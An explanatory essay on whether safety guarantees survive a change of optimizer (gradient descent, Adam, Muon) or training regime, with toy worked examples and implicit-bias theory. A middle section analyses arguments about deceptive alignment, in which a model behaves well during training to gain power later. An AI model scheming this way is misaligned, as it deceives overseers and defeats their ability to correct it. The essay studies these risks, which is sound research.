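# Do safety guarantees survive a change of optimizer or training regime?

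## What does it mean for a safety guarantee to depend on the optimizer?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm called an optimizer starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the network's outputs match a collection of examples. A safety guarantee is a claim about how the trained network will behave, such as that it will refuse certain requests or that its output on some class of inputs will stay within a limit. Some of these claims depend on facts about the optimizer. Engineers sometimes switch optimizers, and they change an optimizer's settings far more often, so it matters whether a claim that holds under one way of training still holds under another.

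### Many settings of the weights fit the same data

The training loss measures how badly a network does on its training examples. For N examples with inputs xᵢ and correct answers yᵢ, a common choice is the squared loss

L(θ) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)²

where θ stands for all the weights together and f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x. The loss is zero exactly when the network gets every training example right. A minimizer is a setting of the weights at which the loss is as low as it can be.

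The number of minimizers depends roughly on how the number of weights, D, compares with the number of equations the training data impose. If each example has q output numbers to match, N examples impose qN equations. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) calls a problem overdetermined if D < qN and overparameterized if D > qN. An overdetermined problem generically has one global minimum, so the only question is whether the optimizer reaches it. An overparameterized problem has a whole surface of minimizers because it has more unknowns than equations, so it also matters which one the optimizer reaches.

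Suppose the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on a single example, the input (2, 1) with correct answer 15. Every pair of weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 15 has zero loss. These pairs form a line that includes (6, 3), (5, 5), (7.5, 0) and (0, 15). On a new input, (0, 1), the model outputs w₂, so these four pairs give 3, 5, 0 and 15. The training data gives no reason to prefer any of these answers. If safety required an output below 4 on this input, only some of the perfect fits would be safe.

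Large networks are in the same position with far more dimensions to spare. Their loss typically has infinitely many global minima, according to *Stochastic Mirror Descent on Overparameterized Nonlinear Models* (2019), and many of those minima do very poorly on new data. Implicit bias is the tendency of an optimizer to reach some of them rather than others, though the loss does not distinguish them. (Some authors, including those of the dynamical-systems paper, reserve the term for a tendency towards minima that generalize well. The wider sense is more useful for safety, where the tendency may be good or bad.)

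### Two forms of guarantee

Write P for the safety property. One could hope to prove an all-minimizer guarantee:

*For every θ that minimizes the training loss, the network with weights θ has property P.*

Or one could settle for an optimizer-relative guarantee:

*The minimizer that optimizer A reaches under training regime R has property P.*

The regime R is everything about how the optimizer runs: batch size, learning rate, initialization, length of training, and stage of training. Initialization and data order are usually random, so a careful statement of the guarantee adds "with probability at least 1 − δ" for some small δ.

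An all-minimizer guarantee would be better, because it would not depend on how the network was trained. For large networks it is usually false. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) provides the classic evidence, from standard image networks trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with the labels replaced by random ones. An Inception network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the randomly labeled training set but 9.78% on test images, about what guessing would achieve. With the true labels, it also reached 100% in training, but 85.75% in testing. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images, training with random labels still produced 95.2% training accuracy.

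The paper also shows that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs of d numbers each, which bears more directly on safety. Suppose we add to n training examples k further inputs on which bad behaviour would matter, and give those k inputs the worst possible labels. A network of the same kind with 2(n + k) + d weights can fit all n + k examples. Its loss on the original n is zero, so it is a minimizer of the original problem, but it misbehaves on all k added inputs. Once the network is big enough, the same construction can violate any property that concerns behaviour outside the training set, except properties that the architecture enforces by itself, such as an output layer that cannot produce a number above 1. Those hold with or without training.

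This proves only that the sabotaged weights exist. It gives no reason to expect ordinary training on honest labels to reach them, and the 85.75% test accuracy suggests that it generally doesn't. Explicit regularization doesn't explain why, because Zhang and colleagues got that figure without weight decay or data augmentation, and turning both on added only about three points. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), which discusses the same experiments, concludes that regularization of this kind is not necessary for good generalization. Something about the combination of data, architecture and training algorithm keeps training away from the bad minimizers. An optimizer-relative guarantee tries to use this. It requires P to hold only for the weights that training actually reaches, which is a much weaker requirement and may well be met.

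A language model can fall on either side of the D < qN rule at different stages of training. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese AI company, trained its DeepSeek-V4-Pro model, with 1.6 trillion weights, on 33 trillion tokens (word fragments). That is about twenty tokens per weight, so the problem is overdetermined and the loss never reaches zero. When engineers later train the same model on a few thousand curated examples, the problem is overparameterized by a huge margin. Even if the overdetermined problem had a unique global minimum, training would not be guaranteed to find it, because the loss of a neural network is non-convex, meaning that it can have many separate valleys. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that different optimizers can settle in valleys where the network behaves in qualitatively different ways.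 They distinguish the functions a network can express from the smaller set that training can reach. An optimizer-relative guarantee is a claim about the reachable set, and it doesn't require the loss to reach zero.

### What the optimizers do to the gradient

Each of the four rules below starts from the gradient ∇L(θ), which lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases.

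**Gradient descent** is the plainest:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ denotes the weights after t steps, and η is the learning rate, which scales each step. Gradient descent moves the weights directly against the gradient.

**Stochastic gradient descent (SGD)** has almost the same form:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ)

Bₜ is a mini-batch, a small random sample of the training examples that the algorithm redraws at each step. SGD replaces the exact gradient with a noisy estimate that takes less computation.

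**Adam**, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps two running averages:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

All operations act on each weight separately. Here gₜ is the mini-batch gradient, mₜ averages it over recent steps, and vₜ averages its square. The constants β₁ and β₂, by default 0.9 and 0.999, control how long old gradients count. Both averages start at zero and so are too small early on. The hats mark the corrected values, m̂ₜ = mₜ/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ/(1 − β₂ᵗ). The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Adam divides each component of the averaged gradient by that component's typical size, so a weight with small gradients moves about as far as a weight with large ones. As Kingma and Ba point out, each weight's step is at most roughly η, and multiplying every gradient by a constant does not change the steps.

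**Muon** is newer and works on whole matrices of weights. In the compact form that *NorMuon* (2025) gives, it reads:

Mₜ = μMₜ₋₁ + Gₜ

Oₜ = orth(Mₜ)

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − ηOₜ

W is one weight matrix, G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, M is a running sum of gradients, and μ sets how fast old gradients fade. The operation orth replaces M with the nearest matrix whose rows or columns are perpendicular and of length one. The singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ splits M into directions (U and V) and strengths (the diagonal of Σ), and orth returns UVᵀ. Muon thus keeps the directions of the accumulated gradient but sets all their strengths to 1, even if they were originally as different as 10 and 0.1.

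In practice, a model "trained with Muon" is trained with a mixture of optimizers. Jordan's *Muon optimizer*, the public code for the method, applies Muon only to the internal weight matrices. It uses AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay (shrinking the weights a little at every step), for the embeddings, the output layer and all single vectors. DeepSeek split the parameters the same way but rescaled the updates, added weight decay to Muon, and approximated orth with ten iterations in two stages instead of the typical five iterations of one kind. So the A in an optimizer-relative guarantee needs a fuller description than the optimizer's name.

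### Changing the optimizer, changing the regime

In the two-weight model, the gradient is always a multiple of (2, 1), so gradient descent from (0, 0) moves along that direction and reaches the line of minimizers at (6, 3). SGD does the same, since there is only one example to sample. Adam cancels the factor of two between the gradient's components, so both weights grow equally and training ends at (5, 5), if one ignores ε and lets the learning rate shrink so that the weights settle. Muon treats the weights as a matrix with a single row, and making a single row orthonormal only rescales it, so Muon also ends at (6, 3). With more rows and columns, Muon and gradient descent would generally follow different paths.

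Suppose someone proves that gradient descent from zero gives an output below 4 on the input (0, 1). The proof is correct, since the output is 3. Switching to Muon happens to keep the output below 4, but switching to Adam gives 5. The guarantee applies to neither switch because it covered only gradient descent, and only a new calculation can show whether the property still holds.

The same effect occurs in very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training and so can be analysed mathematically. *Which Minimizer Does My Neural Network Converge To?* (Nonnenmacher, Reeb and Steinwart, 2020) proves that in such networks AdaGrad, a forerunner of Adam that also rescales each weight's gradient by its past size, generally reaches a different minimizer from gradient descent. In its simplest example, which has one training point like the toy above, the two trained networks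 agree on that point and differ only on new inputs. The paper adds that a suitable choice of rescaling can produce any function of this near-linear kind that fits the data. In this setting, an optimizer-relative guarantee that covers every possible rescaling is therefore an all-minimizer guarantee.

Changing the training regime can weaken a safety guarantee as much as changing the optimizer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists initialization, step size and noise as factors that may strongly affect the solution. For example, gradient descent on a linear model changes the weights only along directions present in the training inputs, so any part of the initial weights in other directions remains after training. Nonnenmacher and colleagues derived the equivalent result for wide networks, where the trained function is a fixed interpolator of the data plus a term from the initialization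 that is zero on every training input but not elsewhere.

Large language models go through several training regimes in sequence. Pretraining is the long first stage, when the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains the same weights further on less data, towards more specific behaviour. After pretraining, DeepSeek fine-tuned separate copies of its model on curated examples for domains such as mathematics and coding, trained them further by reinforcement learning (which raises the probability of outputs that score well), and then trained a single model to imitate these specialists. The loss changes from stage to stage, which changes the set of minimizers. The starting point also changes, because pretraining starts from random weights and each later stage starts from the weights the previous one produced.

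We can imitate this with the toy model. If we pretrain it by gradient descent from zero weights on the input (0, 1) with answer 5, the weights end at (0, 5). If we then fine-tune it on the input (2, 1) with answer 15, the weights end at (4, 7). The output on (0, 1) has changed from 5 to 7, although weights of (5, 5) would have fit both examples.

Changing how the weights are written can also change the outcome, even though A and R stay the same on paper. If we write the second weight as w₂ = 2u and train u instead, the model can express exactly the same functions, but gradient descent from zero now ends at w₁ = 3.75 and w₂ = 7.5. Pascanu and colleagues raise this as an objection to their own position, because rewriting the model might achieve whatever a choice of optimizer achieves. Specifying A in a guarantee therefore means little unless the guarantee also specifies how the weights are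 written.

| Training on input (2, 1), answer 15 | Start (w₁, w₂) | End (w₁, w₂) | Output on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, SGD or Muon | (0, 0) | (6, 3) | 3 |
| Adam | (0, 0) | (5, 5) | 5 |
| Gradient descent after pretraining | (0, 5) | (4, 7) | 7 |
| Gradient descent with w₂ = 2u | (0, 0) | (3.75, 7.5) | 7.5 |

### Theorems, repeated runs and informal arguments

People offer very different things under the name of a guarantee, and a change of optimizer affects them differently.

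Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove that Adam and Muon are each biased towards separating the training classes by a wide margin, with a different measure of width for each. The proof assumes infinitely small steps and a learning rate that decays at a suitable pace. It also assumes that multiplying all weights by a constant multiplies the network's output by a fixed power of that constant, that the weights settle into a fixed direction, that Muon computes orth exactly and that Adam has no ε. An actual training run violates several of these conditions, but having them listed is an advantage because anyone planning a change can check which ones it affects.

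A statistical claim comes from training many times and counting the outcomes. Nonnenmacher and colleagues trained networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using gradient descent, SGD and AdaGrad with initializations of different sizes, five times per setting. All the networks reached the same training error of 10⁻⁵, but their test performance still depended considerably on both the optimizer and the initialization size. Pascanu and colleagues used ten random seeds, and for each seed started every optimizer from identical weights, so that only the optimizer could account for the differences. This approach needs no idealized assumptions, but it covers only the A and R that the experimenters sampled, and a small number of runs is weak evidence for safety. If a dangerous behaviour turned up in a quarter of all runs, a set of ten runs would still fail to show it about one time in eighteen.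 Repeating a pretraining run over 33 trillion tokens ten times is hardly practical, although repeating a short fine-tuning run is practical.

Informal arguments rely on claims about what training tends to find. Pascanu and colleagues, for example, suggest that optimizers which account for interactions between weights make fewer unnecessary weight changes and therefore disturb earlier learning less. They describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a methodological contribution. The best-known case in AI safety is the dispute over deceptive alignment, the possibility that training produces a model that behaves well only during training so that it can pursue other aims later. Both sides appeal to the kind of solution that training finds easily. When such an argument is stated only for "gradient descent", with no training regime specified, there are no listed conditions to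 check, so nobody can tell whether its premises still hold after a switch to Muon or another month of fine-tuning.

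## Which alignment arguments rest on what one optimizer finds?

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) calls deceptive alignment "scheming" when the model behaves well in training to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. To scheme, a model must understand that it is in training and what training rewards (situational awareness). It must also care about what happens after the current episode, the period over which training puts pressure on its behaviour, and conclude that scoring well now is the way to get power later.

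Suppose engineers train a model by rewarding it for collecting gold coins. The resulting model might want coins only in the current episode, or it might want as many coins as possible over all time and cooperate for now so that training does not change its goal. Both models would score perfectly, so the training loss does not distinguish them, and which one training produces depends on implicit bias. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, compares this to a classifier trained on blue shapes of one kind and red shapes of another. The network could fit the data equally well using colour or shape, but in practice it learns colour.

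Hubinger thinks deceptive alignment is the default outcome, Carlsmith gives it a probability of about 25%, and the most optimistic estimate is below 1%. All three estimates involve reasoning about what "SGD" or "gradient descent" tends to do.

### Why training might produce deception

*Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* (Xu, 2020) begins by counting the models that fully pursue the training objective. Such a model might have the objective as its own goal, or its goal might be a pointer to the objective, such as "whatever the trainers want". Both require a quite specific goal. But a model can also pursue the objective as a means to something else, and almost any long-term goal could give it a reason to do so. A randomly chosen model that scores perfectly is therefore probably deceptive.

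This argument is about the set of minimizers and involves no optimizer. It predicts the result of training only if training picks from that set more or less at random, which is doubtful. There are also far more ways to label new photographs wrongly than correctly, yet the network that Zhang and colleagues trained on true labels labeled most of the new ones correctly. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* opens its criticism of Carlsmith's version with a structurally identical argument.

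Xu accepts that SGD could in principle favour aligned models, but argues that it does the opposite. The central premise is that each step makes the model "maximally infinitesimally better" at the training objective. Early in training, the model has a proxy goal that only roughly matches the objective. Once the proxy agrees with the objective in 99% of cases, the benefit of improving it further is 99% smaller, so progress becomes very slow. Meanwhile, the model keeps learning about the world, including how training works. If it learns enough to deceive before its goal is right, it will score well whatever its goal is, and the pressure to correct the goal disappears. Xu illustrates this with invented learning curves in which deception begins at step 125, long before the model has a reliable pointer to the objective. Because the curves are invented, they are not evidence that deception would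 come first in real training.

Hubinger's version considers training with high and low path dependence. Path dependence is high if the final model depends heavily on the route training took, so repeated runs can end in very different models. For example, researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT several times on the same data and got models that generalized very differently. Path dependence is low if similar training processes all converge on essentially the same simple solution. Hubinger's example is grokking, where the behavior of a network learning arithmetic makes little sense for a long time before the network arrives at the exact algorithm. He leans slightly towards low path dependence but considers both plausible.

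With high path dependence, Hubinger expects the model to understand the world, including what its trainers want, before its own goals lead it to do what they want. This leaves room to improve its score. Training could correct the goals bit by bit, or build a pointer to the model's concept of what the trainers want. It could also just make the existing goals long-term, after which the model would work out for itself that complying would serve them. Hubinger considers this last change the simplest and the one that improves the score most, and he assumes that gradient descent follows the steepest path.

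With low path dependence, the outcome of training depends on how simple the final algorithm is and how fast it runs. A deceptive model can have a very simple goal, while an aligned one must encode a complicated goal. The deceptive model is slower because it has to reason from its own goal to good behaviour. Hubinger expects simplicity to matter more than speed, partly because networks barely large enough to fit their data tend to generalize worst.

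### Why it might not

Carlsmith doubts that gradient descent could turn a model's short-term goals into long-term ones. The gradient reflects only the effects of tiny changes to the weights. Extending the model's goals slightly further into the future may not improve its score at all, if it still couldn't escape the trainers' control within that time. Removing the time limit altogether might improve the score, but may not be a tiny change. Carlsmith compares this to turning someone who mostly wants to spend time with his family into a person devoted to the far future by slightly adjusting his synapses. He doesn't think this settles the matter, because very high-dimensional spaces often contain gradual routes that nobody would have guessed.

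The argument for a probability below 1% starts with pretraining. The loss scores each predicted token separately, so a model gains nothing by sacrificing accuracy now for the sake of later tokens. Moreover, situational awareness helps a model to deceive only if it has long-term goals, and long-term goals help only if it has situational awareness. We can write this down by letting s stand for situational awareness and h for how far ahead the model's goals reach. Suppose deception lowers the loss by bsh, while long-term goals raise it by ch because they distract the model from its task. The derivatives of the loss are then

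∂L/∂s = −bh and ∂L/∂h = c − bs.

When s and h are both zero, there is no pressure towards awareness, and there is pressure against long-term goals.

The optimists expect a model in fine-tuning to understand instructions and ethical norms before it has any strong goals of its own. The easiest correction would then be to aim its goals at concepts it already has. Training examples on which a flawed goal scores worse would push the model toward that correction.

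Hubinger also guesses that pretraining alone won't produce deception, because predicting text is a simple goal. The disagreement is mainly about fine-tuning, where both sides assume that knowledge comes before goals. They disagree about which change is easier, so Hubinger concludes that training will extend a bad goal into the future, while the optimists conclude that it will replace the bad goal with a good one.

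Carlsmith describes this as a question of which fully rewarded goal is "nearest" to the model's current one. Deceptive goals outnumber aligned ones, which makes the nearest goal more likely to be deceptive, just as the nearest restaurant to someone's house is probably Chinese if there are a hundred Chinese restaurants and ten Mexican ones within ten miles. But earlier training has pushed the model towards the intended goal, so some aligned goals should also be close.

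### Which premises depend on SGD?

The premises behind both conclusions range from facts about the loss to facts about how SGD in particular takes its steps.

| Premise | Makes deception look | Holds for |
|---|---|---|
| Many long-term goals would motivate good behaviour in training | Likely | Any training method |
| Pretraining does not reward sacrificing one token for later ones | Unlikely | Any method that lowers this loss |
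| Simpler algorithms free weights for other uses | Likely | Any method that lowers the loss |
| Training follows only gains that tiny changes reveal | Unlikely | Small gradient steps in general |
| A property with no gradient towards it does not develop | Unlikely | SGD and roughly Adam, if the property has its own weights |
| A nearly correct goal improves very slowly | Likely | SGD; doubtful for Adam and Muon |
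| Training makes the change that is "steepest" or "nearest" | Either | Each optimizer, by its own measure of distance |
| A deceptive model's goal stays fixed | Likely | SGD without weight decay, if the leftover gradients are tiny |

**Slow improvement.** Xu's claim about the last 1% of cases relies on SGD taking smaller steps when the gradient is smaller. Adam largely removes this connection. If a weight matters only in the 1% of cases where the proxy goal is wrong, its gradient with very large batches is small but steady, and Adam scales it up enough to eliminate the slowdown. With one example per step, the weight gets a gradient g about once in a hundred steps. Adam's average gradient is then about 0.01g, and its average squared gradient is about 0.01g², whose square root is 0.1g. The average step is therefore about a tenth of the learning rate, so progress is ten times slower than if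 every example mattered, compared with a hundred times slower under SGD.

This calculation assumes the weight does nothing else. If it also receives large, fluctuating gradients from the other 99% of cases, those gradients dominate Adam's denominator and the slowdown is again roughly a hundredfold. Whether Xu's premise holds under Adam therefore depends on how the network shares its weights between tasks. Nobody knows how networks share weights in the case of goals.

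Muon makes a similar correction to whole directions in a weight matrix, since it moves equally far in strong and weak ones. If better knowledge of the world were the strong direction and a more accurate goal the weak one, Muon would help the goal's accuracy catch up with the knowledge. But it would also amplify a weak gradient towards deception. In the formula above, if h is 0.01, the pressure towards situational awareness is only 0.01b. SGD would barely move s in response, but Adam could move it at nearly full speed if s had its own weight.

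The argument for a probability below 1% treats the partial derivatives as independent of each other. Adam keeps the updates mostly separate because it rescales each weight's update on its own, but Muon mixes them by orthogonalizing the whole matrix. For example, if the accumulated gradient of a two-by-two weight matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), orthogonalizing it gives rows of about (0.45, 0.89) and (0.89, −0.45). The last weight had no gradient, but Muon moves it half as far as the weights that move most. A weight can therefore change under Muon even if its own gradient is zero. This gives no reason to think that Muon would move a model towards long-term goals, because the extra movement could go either way.

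Even under SGD, the premise holds only if a property has its own weights. If long-term planning shares weights with ordinary skills, training those skills may also change the planning.

**The nearest solution.** Carlsmith uses "nearest" to mean roughly the change in the direction of the steepest gradient, but the steepest direction depends on how one measures the size of a step. In the two-weight example from the previous section, (6, 3) is the perfect fit nearest to (0, 0) in a straight line, and gradient descent finds it. If distance is instead the largest change to any single weight, the nearest perfect fit is (5, 5), which Adam finds.

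The difference can be much bigger in a large network. Changing one weight by 1 gives a straight-line distance of 1, while changing 10,000 weights by 0.02 each gives a distance of 2, so the single change is nearer. If distance is instead the largest change to any weight, the distances are 1 and 0.02, so the spread-out change is fifty times nearer.

This matters for one of Carlsmith's reasons for optimism. He suspects that a model's goals are spread over a "tangled kludge" of heuristics and impulses, and that redirecting all of it towards long-term power would take more work than adjusting it to a similar short-term goal. If the redirection consists of many small changes, it may be easier for Adam than for SGD. But Adam may also make it easier to train a model to be honest, if that requires many small changes too.

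**Fixed goals.** Hubinger argues that once a model is deceptive, its goal no longer affects its score, so gradients stop changing the goal, except through regularization. Carlsmith objects that the goal might then drift. Adam makes drift a bigger concern, because it can turn tiny, noisy gradients into steps of ordinary size, as long as the gradients are well above ε. Engineers also commonly use weight decay with both Adam and Muon, which adds further pressure toward drift. A model that expects its goal to drift has less reason to protect it by behaving well, so in this case changing the optimizer would weaken the argument for expecting deception.

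**Simplicity.** Carlsmith's *Simplicity arguments for scheming* gives two reasons why training might favour simple algorithms. First, simple algorithms leave more weights available for other tasks, which lowers the loss under any optimizer. Second, evidence from Mingard and colleagues suggests that randomly initialized networks are more likely to compute simple functions before any training, and that SGD finds a given function about as often as random sampling would. If so, the bias comes mostly from the architecture and the initialization, and a new optimizer would share it to the extent that it also resembles random sampling. Experiments are needed to determine whether optimizers differ in their simplicity bias.

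Even if the bias exists, Carlsmith thinks it may give deceptive models very little advantage. Every capable model has to understand concepts such as honesty, so a deceptive model can save weights only on specifying which concept its goal refers to. Picking one of 2⁵⁰ concepts takes at most 50 bits on average. At one weight per bit, a deceptive model would save at most about 50 weights out of a trillion. Even a slight difference between two optimizers' biases could matter more than an advantage this small.

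### Is "SGD" just shorthand for gradient-based training?

The discussion above surely takes the word "SGD" more literally than the texts do. Hubinger describes deception as the default outcome of "machine learning" and uses that term interchangeably with "gradient descent" and "SGD". Carlsmith's 25% is conditional on "baseline machine learning methods", such as pretraining followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, and doesn't specify an optimizer. The text that argues for less than 1% says explicitly that a method without gradients and local steps would undermine parts of its argument, but that such a method is unlikely to replace current ones.

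But on this reading the arguments are for a stronger claim, that all the gradient-based optimizers engineers might use lead to the same kind of model. Some of the arguments can support that claim better than others.

Changing the optimizer doesn't affect the counting argument, but only because that argument never described training. Hubinger's argument from low path dependence also holds up fairly well, provided that training with SGD and training with Muon count as "similar" processes. Nonnenmacher and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they do, having shown that different optimizers can reach different functions in very wide networks. However, they did not show that these differences are anywhere near as large as the difference between an honest model and a deceptive one.

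High path dependence is much harder to reconcile with the broad reading. If two runs with the same optimizer can produce very different models, there is little reason to expect SGD and Muon to produce similar ones. Hubinger could reply that the path to deception is so much shorter than the alternatives that every optimizer would take it, but then deception wouldn't be path-dependent.

Xu's argument holds in part when the optimizer changes. With any optimizer, knowledge of the world is useful on nearly every example, while the last improvements to a goal are useful on very few. But the conclusion depends on whether the model learns to deceive before its goal is right, and Adam and Muon change the relative speeds at which these develop. Carlsmith's objection about tiny steps holds up better because both optimizers still work from local gradients, although a large learning rate could make the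 steps larger.

Most of the argument for less than 1% survives a change to Adam, because it relies on what the loss rewards and on the order in which models learn things. Muon undermines the inference that no gradient means no change. The argument is more vulnerable to a change of training regime. It assumes that a large amount of pretraining comes first and that engineers begin fine-tuning with fairly short tasks, with an exception for robotics and other areas where pretraining data may be scarce. A company that trained a model on very long tasks from an early stage would violate one of these assumptions, even if it kept the same optimizer.

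Carlsmith's 25% estimate covers so many possible training methods that a new optimizer doesn't contradict it. He describes it as a gut estimate rather than the output of a quantitative model. Someone who learned that a company had switched from AdamW to Muon would have no good way to tell whether to raise or lower it.

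## Do gradient descent, Adam and Muon provably choose different solutions?

Gradient descent, Adam and Muon provably approach different solutions when they train linear classifiers, and mathematicians have identified each solution. A weaker result of the same kind covers some neural networks. Both results assume idealized optimizers that run forever on data the model can classify perfectly.

### Why only the direction of the weights matters

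The toy model in the first section used the squared loss, which has finite minimizers. Classifiers usually use the logistic loss or its extension to many classes, the cross-entropy loss, which is also what language models use to predict the next token. Suppose each training example has an input Xᵢ and a label yᵢ of +1 or −1, and the model gives it the score ⟨Xᵢ, W⟩, meaning that it multiplies matching entries of the input and the weights and adds up the products. A positive score means class +1. The logistic loss is

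L(W) = (1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ⟨Xᵢ, W⟩))

The data are linearly separable if some W gives every example a score with the right sign. Doubling such a W doubles every score, which lowers the loss. Repeated doubling brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, but no W makes it exactly zero. The loss therefore has no minimizer, and an optimizer can drive it towards zero only by making the weights grow without bound.

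Scaling the weights doesn't change the sign of any score, so the model predicts the same class. The optimizer therefore affects predictions only through the direction in which the weights grow. *From Approximation to Emergence* contrasts this with regression, where each of the infinitely many solutions has finite weights. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, points out that many directions separate the training data and that some do much better on new data than others.

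To rank the directions, we can scale W to size one and look at the lowest score yᵢ⟨Xᵢ, W⟩ among the training examples. This is the margin. The largest margin available is

γ = max over ‖W‖ ≤ 1 of minᵢ yᵢ⟨Xᵢ, W⟩

and the W that achieves it points in the max-margin direction. Equivalently, it is the direction of the smallest weights that score at least 1 on every example. Everything depends on what "size" means, because there are many ways to measure the size of a matrix, called norms, and each one has its own max-margin direction.

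### Steepest descent in a norm

A small change Δ in the weights changes the loss by about ⟨∇L, Δ⟩. Steepest descent takes the step of a fixed size that makes this as negative as possible, so the step depends on which norm we use to measure size.

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is the Euclidean length of the matrix written out as a vector. The steepest descent step in this norm points directly against the gradient, as in gradient descent.

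If the size of an update is instead measured by its largest absolute entry, the limit applies to each entry separately, so every entry should move the full distance in whichever direction lowers the loss. This is sign descent, which keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. Adam reduces to sign descent if its running averages have no memory and ε is zero, because it then divides each gradient entry by its own absolute value. With memory, Adam isn't exactly steepest descent in any norm, but it comes close to sign descent when the learning rate is small enough that the gradient barely changes between steps.

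The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A step with spectral norm 1 can have all its singular values equal to 1, and the steepest such step does. If the gradient's singular value decomposition is UΣVᵀ, that step is −UVᵀ, which is Muon's update without momentum.

Normalized steepest descent ends up maximizing the margin measured in the same norm that defines its step. *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) proves this. The core of the proof is short and is easiest to follow with the loss exp(−score), which is almost the same as the logistic loss once the scores are large.

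Let W* be weights of size one that achieve the maximum margin γ. Moving the weights a unit distance along W* raises every training score by at least γ, so the loss shrinks by a factor of at least e^γ. Steepest descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, so it lowers the loss at least as fast as moving along W* would. After it has moved a total distance S, the loss is at most a constant times e^(−γS), so every training score is at least γS minus a constant. The size of the weights is at most S plus their starting size. Dividing the score by the size gives a margin that tends to γ as S grows, since γ is the maximum.

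The argument leaves out the curvature of the loss, which matters when steps are long. A learning rate that shrinks towards zero removes this problem, as long as it shrinks slowly enough that S still goes to infinity.

### One training example, three solutions

Take a model with a 2×2 weight matrix, starting at zero, and a single training example with label +1:

A = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

The gradient of the logistic loss is always a negative number times A, so gradient descent moves along A. Sign descent moves along J, the matrix with every entry equal to 1, because all entries of A are positive. Idealized Adam also moves along J here, because the gradient's entries keep their proportions throughout training. Muon moves along UVᵀ, where U and V come from the singular value decomposition A = UΣVᵀ. A is symmetric with positive eigenvalues 3 and 1, which are therefore also its singular values, so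 U and V are equal and UVᵀ is the identity matrix I.

To compare the results, scale each one to score exactly 1 on A. The products are ⟨A, A⟩ = 10, ⟨A, I⟩ = 4 and ⟨A, J⟩ = 6, so the scaled weights are A/10, I/4 and J/6. Now give the three models two new inputs:

B = [[1, −3], [0, 1]] and C = [[1, −5], [0, 1]]

| Method | Weights | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Largest entry | Score on B | Score on C |
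|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | A/10 | 0.316 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Idealized Muon | I/4 | 0.354 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sign descent, idealized Adam | J/6 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.167 | −1/6 | −0.5 |

Each method found weights that were the smallest in its own norm but not in the other two. All three fit the training example, but they classify the new inputs differently. If safety required the model to put B in class +1, only Adam would fail, and if it required the model to put C in class −1, only Muon would fail.

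The disagreement comes from the top right entry of the input. If that entry is −k, the scores are (4 − k)/10 for gradient descent, (2 − k)/6 for sign descent, and 0.5 for Muon whatever k is, because Muon's solution puts no weight on the off-diagonal entries. All three scores are positive when k is below 2, so the methods agree there.

The models' conflicting predictions also become more confident as training continues, because the scores keep growing. When each model scores 10 on A, with a loss of about 0.00005, the Muon model gives C a 99.3% probability of being in class +1, and the Adam model gives it 0.7%.

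The margin is also a safety guarantee, because it sets a minimum on how much an attacker must change a training input to change the predicted class. In the example, an attacker who wants to bring the score on A down to zero has to change the entries by a total of at least 5 under gradient descent, 4 under Muon and 6 under Adam. Measured by the Frobenius norm, the minimum changes are about 3.16, 2.83 and 3, respectively. So only the Adam model withstands every attack with a total change below 5.5, while only the gradient descent model withstands every attack with a Frobenius norm below 3.1.

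*From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) uses a similar problem with one training matrix, which is diagonal with entries 2 and 1. Gradient descent learns two weights in the same two-to-one ratio, while idealized Muon makes them equal.

### The theorems for linear models

With many training examples, the gradient no longer has a fixed direction, and it takes a theorem to say where the weights end up. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved the classic one for gradient descent in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. They assume separable data, a fixed learning rate below a limit that depends on the data, and a smooth loss that falls off exponentially for large scores, as the logistic loss does. Then, from any starting weights,

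w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector, in Euclidean length, that scores at least 1 on every example. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset, so the first term eventually dominates.

This happens because exp(−score) is far larger for low scores than for high ones. As the weights grow, almost all of the gradient comes from the examples with the lowest scores, called support vectors. The weights therefore end up as a sum of positive multiples of the support vectors, and this condition identifies the max-margin solution.

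The limiting direction doesn't depend on the starting weights, unlike the solution in the first section's regression example, which pretraining permanently affected. It also doesn't depend on the learning rate, as long as the rate is small enough. In the same paper's experiments, adding momentum or using mini-batches didn't change the direction either, but switching to Adam did. On a small two-dimensional dataset with one coordinate stretched twentyfold, Adam had still not reached the Euclidean max-margin direction after two million passes through the data.

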